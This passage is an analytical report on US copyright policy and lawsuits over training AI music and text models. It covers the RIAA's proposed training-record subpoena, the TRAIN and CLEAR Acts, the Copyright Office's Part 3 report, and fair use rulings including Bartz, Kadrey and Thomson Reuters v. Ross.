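The associations' main tool for obtaining the records was a new kind of subpoena, meant to solve what they called a "chicken and egg problem". A US copyright owner generally has to register and identify the works at issue before suing, but can use the court's power to demand documents only after the suit has begun. An owner who doesn't know which works a developer copied may therefore be unable to bring the suit needed to find out.

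Annex B of the comments contains draft legislation. Suppose an independent label suspects that a developer trained a song generator on its catalogue. The label would send a proposed subpoena to the clerk of any federal district court, with a sworn declaration that it has a "subjective good faith belief" that the developer used its works. The belief would have to be honest, but the draft doesn't require it to be reasonable. The label would also swear to use any records it obtained only to protect its rights.

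If the paperwork was in order, the clerk would sign the subpoena without a judge reviewing the label's reasons. The developer would then have to promptly hand over its records and copies of its training data. The time limit for suing, normally three years, would pause until it was clear whether the developer had complied.

A developer that refused, or had kept no records, would face a legal presumption against it, which the associations described in two ways. In the main text, the court would presume that the developer had copied the works, which is enough to let a lawsuit begin. In Annex B, it would presume that the developer had "willfully infringed" the owner's rights. That goes much further, because copying that is fair use isn't infringement. Wilful infringement also raises the maximum statutory damages from $30,000 to $150,000 per work. The developer could rebut either presumption,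 but under Annex B, poor record-keeping alone would be enough for the court to presume deliberate infringement.

The draft also lets an owner demand too much. It doesn't limit requests for training data to the owner's own works, so the owner of one song could ask for copies of everyone else's. That would spread copyrighted recordings further, which the associations had said disclosure must not do.

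The procedure is loosely modelled on Section 512(h) of the Copyright Act, which lets owners ask online services to identify alleged infringers. The RIAA used that section against file-sharers until 2003, when a federal appeals court held that it didn't apply to Verizon, whose network only carried the files. A Section 512(h) subpoena typically produces a name and address, so it is much less intrusive than a demand for a training dataset.

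The subpoena addresses a real problem, which affects small labels more than major ones. The major labels were able to sue Suno and Udio in June 2024 without any training records because they own so many famous songs that they could prompt the generators and look for resemblances. A small label with an obscure catalogue is much less likely to find evidence this way.

### From the Copyright Office to the White House

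The RIAA raised the subpoena again when Doroshow and Chertkof met Copyright Office staff by video on 23 April 2024. According to the RIAA's *Summary of Ex Parte Meeting on April 23, 2024* (2024), they spent most of the meeting on a proposed federal right in a person's voice and likeness. They briefly mentioned the "black-box" nature of AI systems and asked the Office to consider the Annex B proposal.

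On 14 March 2025, the music organisations responded to the Trump administration's request for ideas for an AI Action Plan. They asked for less on training records than the RIAA had in 2023. Developers would still keep adequate records, but the public would get "reasonable summaries", detailed enough for copyright owners to tell whether a developer had used their works without a licence.

In a statement on the filing (RIAA, 2025), Glazier compared unlicensed training to distillation, training a model on the outputs of a rival's model. AI companies object when competitors distil their models. Glazier agreed that this was wrong, and added that "ripping off creators through unlicensed copying to create competing works is also wrong".

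This works well as an appeal to fairness, because a company that complains of distillation while training on unlicensed songs has to explain the difference. It is a poor legal comparison, because developers' complaints about distillation rest largely on their terms of service, and a label usually has no contract with a company that scrapes its music. The music organisations also told the White House that copyright should protect only human expression. A model's outputs generally have no copyright under that view, so copying them isn't the same wrong as copying a record.

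The submission also asked the government to oppose text and data mining exceptions in other countries' copyright laws. These exceptions permit copying for computational analysis without a licence. In 2023 A2IM and the RIAA had criticised Japan's exception, which dates from 2009 and was broadened in 2018, and Singapore's, which covers commercial copying. They also opposed the European Union's version, which lets owners opt out. Britain considered a broad exception in 2022, dropped it, and revived the idea with an opt-out in December 2024.

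The organisations called such exceptions a "trojan horse" for taking American works, and said they would drive AI development overseas. A developer who can train legally in Singapore does have less reason to buy an American licence, but that also gives a government worried about losing AI companies a reason to loosen its own law. The organisations accepted that some exceptions might be justified for "very specific types of unprotected data", which concedes little because copying data that copyright doesn't protect requires no exception.

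### The disclosure bills in Congress

The TRAIN Act turns the subpoena idea into a bill. When Senator Peter Welch introduced it in November 2024, Glazier called it an "important, narrow measure", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Music industry backs new 'TRAIN Act' requiring transparency*. A bipartisan group of four senators, including Welch, reintroduced it in July 2025. Glazier also endorsed the House version, which Representatives Madeleine Dean and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 22 January 2026.

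Like Annex B, the bill would let an owner with a good-faith belief obtain a subpoena through a district court. It corrects two of the draft's faults. The *TRAIN Act of 2025 One Pager* (2025), from Senator Welch's office, says a developer would have to disclose only the training material that contains the owner's works. If the developer failed to comply, it would be presumed to have copied those works, but not to have infringed wilfully. It is therefore fair to call the bill "narrow", but less fair to call the RIAA's original draft that.

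The TRAIN Act would not require a licence or decide whether training is fair use. The law firm AGG, in *Knowing Is (Only) Half the Battle*, argues that transparency without accountability may only inform creators that they are losing their rights. That understates the bill's value, because an owner who learns which works a developer copied can at least sue over them, though the owner would still have to defeat the fair use defence.

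The U.S. Senate's *Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting Act* (2026), or CLEAR Act, which Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis introduced on 10 February 2026, would require developers to disclose training data without waiting for an owner to ask. They would have to notify the Copyright Office at least 30 days before releasing a generative model or using it commercially, even internally. The notice would contain a "sufficiently detailed summary of each copyrighted work" in the training data, and the Office would put it in a public database. Models already in use would need notices too. The bill mostly covers registered works, so it would do little for owners who never registered.

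An owner could sue a developer who filed no notice. The court could impose a penalty of at least $5,000 for each failure, up to $2.5 million a year, but the money would go to the Copyright Office. The owner could recover legal fees and get an order stopping the developer from using the work until it filed. For a large AI company, that order would be a greater threat than the fine. The bill leaves the form and content of the notices to the Copyright Office, so it doesn't settle whether a developer would have to list ISRCs. Doroshow endorsed the bill for the RIAA as "an important step", in *What They're Saying* (2026), a collection of statements published by Senator Schiff's office.

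Other proposals would go beyond disclosure and make developers liable for training on some or all copyrighted material. Giella lists two Senate bills and a discussion draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. These conflict with the March 2026 legislative framework from the White House, which asked Congress to leave the fair use question to the courts. In the framework, the White House also suggested letting copyright owners negotiate collectively with AI companies without antitrust liability, which the RIAA had said in 2023 it could accept.

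In late November 2026, all of these measures were still proposals. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

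## How the Copyright Office and the courts have answered, 2024 to 2026

The Copyright Office answered the 2023 comments in three reports. In Part 1, released on 31 July 2024, it recommended a federal law against unauthorised digital replicas of a person's voice or appearance. Senators introduced a bill to create such a law, the NO FAKES Act, the same day. The RIAA, which had already asked for a law of this kind, backed the bill. In Part 2, released on 29 January 2025, the Office reaffirmed that copyright protects only human authorship, so typing a prompt doesn't by itself make someone the author of the resulting song. The RIAA and its allies took much the same view in their submission to the White House that March.

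Part 3 is about training. The Office released it on 9 May 2025 as a "pre-publication version", in response to inquiries from Congress.

### Part 3 and the RIAA's position

In 2020 the RIAA denied that training is transformative by default. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) took a middle position. The Office wrote that training on a large and varied dataset will often be transformative, but that the degree depends on what the developer does with the model. One of its examples strongly favors the labels. A developer who trains a model on recordings to generate new recordings is trying to satisfy the same listeners, and the Office called that use "at best, modestly transformative". It considered using the same model to remove distortion from old recordings more transformative.

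The Office also called the comparison between AI training and human learning faulty. It reasoned that a student can't copy every book in a library and justify it as self-education. The RIAA had earlier given a similar reply, that the human reader bought the book first.

CCIA, the technology trade group, was among the defenders of unlicensed training that had told the Office such training was highly transformative. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued that a model helps its users create new works, and that *Google v. Oracle* favours copying for that purpose. The EFF's argument is strongest for a musician who uses a generator as one tool among several, and weaker for someone who types a sentence and uploads the result, because under Part 2 that person probably hasn't authored anything.

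On the fourth factor, the Office accepted market dilution, the theory that AI outputs can harm a work's market by flooding it with competing material even when no output copies that work. It acknowledged that this was uncharted territory, but argued mainly that Congress told courts to consider the effect on a work's potential market without limiting the kinds of effect that count. It cited Universal's warning about a market saturated with AI music. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026) points out that dilution doesn't appear in the text of the Copyright Act and that no controlling fair use decision has clearly adopted it. The Office also counted imitation of an artist's style as a possible harm, although copyright doesn't protect style. That position is even harder to justify for recordings, because Section 114(b) expressly allows sound-alikes.

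The Copyright Office accepted lost licence fees, the other harm the RIAA had claimed, but only where developers can get licences or soon will be able to. In those cases, unlicensed copying counts against the developer under the fourth fair use factor. That factor may favour the developer if licensing proves impossible for some kinds of work. This test helps labels with large, well-organised catalogues, but it gives less support to the RIAA's later claim that developers must license any copyrighted work they train on.

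The Office and the RIAA were closest on how licensing should work. The Office agreed that an opt-out rule is inconsistent with the principle of consent, and it preferred to let the licensing market develop, as Cline Williams' *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part Three in Series on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes. But the RIAA had rejected both compulsory licences and extended collective licensing. The Office would consider a compulsory licence if the market clearly failed, and it suggested considering extended collective licensing for sectors where voluntary deals don't work. Part 3 has no section on training records, so it did not advance the RIAA's proposed subpoena.

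*Donald Trump fires top US copyright official* (Music Business Worldwide, 2025) quotes the sentence from the Copyright Office that labels liked best. In that sentence, the Office wrote that commercial use of "vast troves of copyrighted works" to produce competing content "goes beyond established fair use boundaries", especially when the developer got the works illegally. But it declined to prejudge any case, and expected some training to qualify as fair use and some not to.

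Neither the RIAA nor Glazier appears to have published a response to Part 3. The film studios responded within three days, in the Motion Picture Association's *MPA Statement on U.S. Copyright Office's Report on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and praised the Office for recognising that fair use must be judged case by case. The RIAA's view of dilution is easier to find in its later court briefs.

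### The dismissal of Shira Perlmutter

On 8 May 2025, the day before the Office released Part 3, the Trump administration fired the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden. On 10 May the White House emailed Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, to say it was terminating her position. Representative Joe Morelle, a Democrat, said it was "no coincidence" that this came less than a day after she refused to "rubber-stamp" Elon Musk's plans to mine copyrighted works. The timing is suggestive, but Morelle offered no other evidence, and the administration had already begun replacing the library's leadership when it fired Hayden, before Part 3 came out.

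Perlmutter sued on 22 May, arguing that the president had no power to remove her. The federal appeals court in Washington later issued an order allowing her to stay in office during the case, and on 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court refused to suspend that order. The courts have not yet decided who may dismiss a Register.

The Office had promised a final version of Part 3 "in the near future", with no substantive changes expected. It had not published one by July 2026, when Lowenstein Sandler wrote that Perlmutter's continued tenure made publication more likely. Even a final version wouldn't bind a court, but judges may follow the Office's reasoning where it persuades them, and they can already do that with the pre-publication text.

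### Bartz and Kadrey

Six weeks after Part 3 came out, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on fair use within two days of each other, in cases about books and language models. Both found training highly transformative, but they disagreed about dilution.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Judge William Alsup held on 23 June 2025 that training on their books was fair use. The authors had argued that Claude would produce a flood of competing books. Alsup said this was no different from complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well leads to more competing books, and that copyright law doesn't protect authors from such competition.

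Alsup treated Anthropic's library separately. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books to keep, and he held that fair use did not excuse this. Anthropic agreed that September to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims. Labels can use this part of the ruling even if they lose on training, because Suno has admitted taking audio from YouTube, which Universal and Sony call piracy.

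Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* on 25 June. He thought the comparison with schoolchildren was poor, because a person who learns to write can't produce countless competing works in a fraction of the time. He expected dilution to defeat fair use in many cases. But he ruled for Meta, because the thirteen authors suing it had barely raised the argument and offered no real evidence that Meta's models were diluting the market for their books.

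Chhabria's reasoning fits music generators well, since they sell songs to people who want songs, but his result shows that labels need figures to prove market harm. Both judges rejected the RIAA's second kind of harm, refusing to count the fees that authors might have earned by licensing their books for training. Chhabria did so because he found the argument circular. The Copyright Office sides with the RIAA on this kind of harm.

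### What dilution would cost a musician

Streaming services generally pay out a share of their revenue, divided according to streams. Suppose a service has $100 million to distribute for a month in which people play 20 billion tracks. Each stream earns half a cent, so a singer with a million streams gets $5,000. If 10% of every artist's plays go to AI tracks instead, she loses $500, and if 0.5% do, she loses $25.

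The result is the same if her listeners all stay and bots play the AI tracks. She keeps her million streams, but the same money is divided among more plays, so each one earns less.

The French streaming service Deezer says it was receiving over 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in November 2025, more than 34% of its daily deliveries. By July 2026 the number was nearly 90,000, more than half of new uploads, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects 'fair use' defense over AI training* (2026). But in 2025 Deezer put fully AI-generated music at only about 0.5% of its streams, and said that up to 70% of those streams were fraudulent. Treating the share of uploads as a share of royalties would put the singer's loss at $2,500, which is a hundred times too high.

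Deezer also says that it excludes fraudulent streams from royalty payments. If it catches all of them, her loss falls below $10. But Deezer is only one service, with its own detection software, and the average doesn't show how losses differ between musicians. A pianist who records background music for studying is probably at greater risk than a singer with devoted fans.

A label could cite the growth in uploads as a sign of future harm, but it would still have to show that people will listen to them. It would also have to show how much of the dilution results from unlicensed copying, which is harder because a generator trained entirely on licensed music would dilute the pool too.

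### The suits against Suno and Udio

A court is most likely to settle this question in the labels' own cases. On 24 June 2024, record companies from all three major groups sued Suno in Massachusetts and Udio in New York. The RIAA announced the suits but is not a plaintiff. In his statement that day, Glazier said record companies were already working with responsible AI developers. He accused Suno and Udio of calling it fair to take the work of an artist's lifetime and "exploit it for their own profit", with no permission or payment.

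The two companies pleaded fair use. Suno admitted in its answer that its training data included "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet, according to Music Business Worldwide. It argues that it used the files to derive statistical patterns and that its songs are new. It has also pleaded copyright misuse, a defence against owners who use a copyright to restrain competition beyond what the law allows.

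Universal and Warner have since settled with Udio, and Warner has settled with Suno. But Sony filed a second New York suit against Udio in July 2026, over thousands more recordings, after the court refused to let it expand the first, according to Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator*. Universal and Sony likewise filed a second suit against Suno in Massachusetts on 18 September. PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) reports that the new complaint covers 60,202 recordings, compared with about 560 in the original case.

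Statutory damages run from $750 to $150,000 per work, so the total for 60,202 works would be between about $45 million and $9 billion. A court would be very unlikely to award the maximum, but the possibility gives Suno a strong reason to settle before a judge rules on fair use.

No judge had ruled on fair use in the Suno case by 30 October 2026. On that day Suno asked the court to pause the second suit until the court rules on fair use in the first, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). Suno has also been trying to make Apple, which isn't a party, testify about its talks with the labels and its data on streaming fraud. PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to make Apple sit for a deposition* (2026) reports that Suno considers this evidence relevant to market harm. If most streams of AI music come from bots, Suno can blame fraudsters for much of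 the dilution, though the labels can reply that the fraudsters use Suno's songs.

### A ruling about a legal search tool

The first appeals court to rule on AI training did so in a much smaller case. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in a judge's opinion. Ross hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos, each pairing a legal question with passages from opinions. The contractor's staff based many of the questions on headnotes. Ross's software learned from the memos which passages answer which kinds of question. Users saw only passages from the opinions, which are in the public domain.

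On 25 November 2025, the RIAA and NMPA filed an amicus brief, which is filed by someone who is not a party to the case. They told the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, that training on copyrighted works to create a competing product "cannot qualify as fair use". The RIAA's wording in 2023 had been softer: "rarely, if ever". The associations argued, as the Office had in Part 3, that AI songs flood the market, and that they "dilute royalty pools by diverting payments to fictional bands". As evidence, they cited Deezer's upload figures from that month, which don't show that any payments were diverted.

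Thomson Reuters won on 29 September 2026. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the court filed its opinion under seal and released it the next day. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves wrote in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026) that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court held that Ross's use of the headnotes was not fair because it served a highly similar purpose and Ross aspired to compete directly with Thomson Reuters.

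The ruling helps the RIAA in one important way, because Ross lost despite arguing that its copying was internal and that its outputs infringed nothing. Suno says much the same about its songs. Brinsa thinks the court cared less about the training step than about the model's purpose, which is how the RIAA has wanted judges to look at training since 2023. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, wrote for the Copyright Alliance that generative AI companies should be concerned.

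But Ross's tool was not generative, and the court stressed this. Ross also advertised against one named product at similar prices, and some law firms switched to it. Few people will give up a particular album because Suno exists, so the labels would have to argue that a generator competes with recorded music as a whole, which is the dilution argument again. On the other hand, Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* notes that the trial judge had counted the second factor in Ross's favour. An AI music company is unlikely to get that benefit, because songs are far more creative than headnotes. The decision also doesn't bind the courts in Massachusetts, New York or California, where the main music cases are.

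Authors Alliance, which had filed a brief in the appeal, objected in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court had misapplied the merger doctrine and done fair use a disservice. Under that doctrine, copyright doesn't protect a sentence if its idea can be expressed in only a few ways. The objection is serious when the sentence restates a rule of law, but it would be little help to a company that copied whole songs.

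In 2026 the Justice Department sided with AI developers by filing a brief that supported fair use in the copyright litigation against OpenAI. Ross drew the Third Circuit's attention to the department's position shortly before the ruling, and Thomson Reuters replied that the position didn't support Ross, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. The court ruled against Ross within the month. The brief still makes it harder for the RIAA to cite Part 3 as the government's view, because the Copyright Office and the Justice Department now publicly disagree, although neither can bind a judge.

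### The lyrics case

The RIAA's other brief concerns Anthropic, which Concord, ABKCO and Universal's publishing arm sued in 2023 for using lyrics from hundreds of songs to train Claude. Because the case is about compositions, Section 114(b) doesn't apply.

In March 2026 the RIAA and other music associations urged Judge Eumi Lee to reject fair use. They argued that Claude and similar systems can write lyrics for thousands of songs in the time a person takes to write one. *Music trade associations say Anthropic's copying not fair use in US case* (MLex, 2026) quotes them as saying that the harm to human lyricists is "very real, and it is severe". The systems are that fast, but whether anyone sings or buys the lyrics is a separate question, similar to the one about Deezer's uploads. The case against Claude is also harder to make than the case against Suno, because most people use Claude for things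 other than songwriting, which makes its training look more transformative under the Copyright Office's approach.

At a hearing on 21 October, Lee seemed open to Anthropic's defence and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. But at a second hearing on 30 October, she called the company's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the kinds of output at issue, Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reported. The hearing ended without a ruling from her. On 4 November a judge dismissed the publishers' claims over another 20,000 songs but allowed them to amend their complaint.
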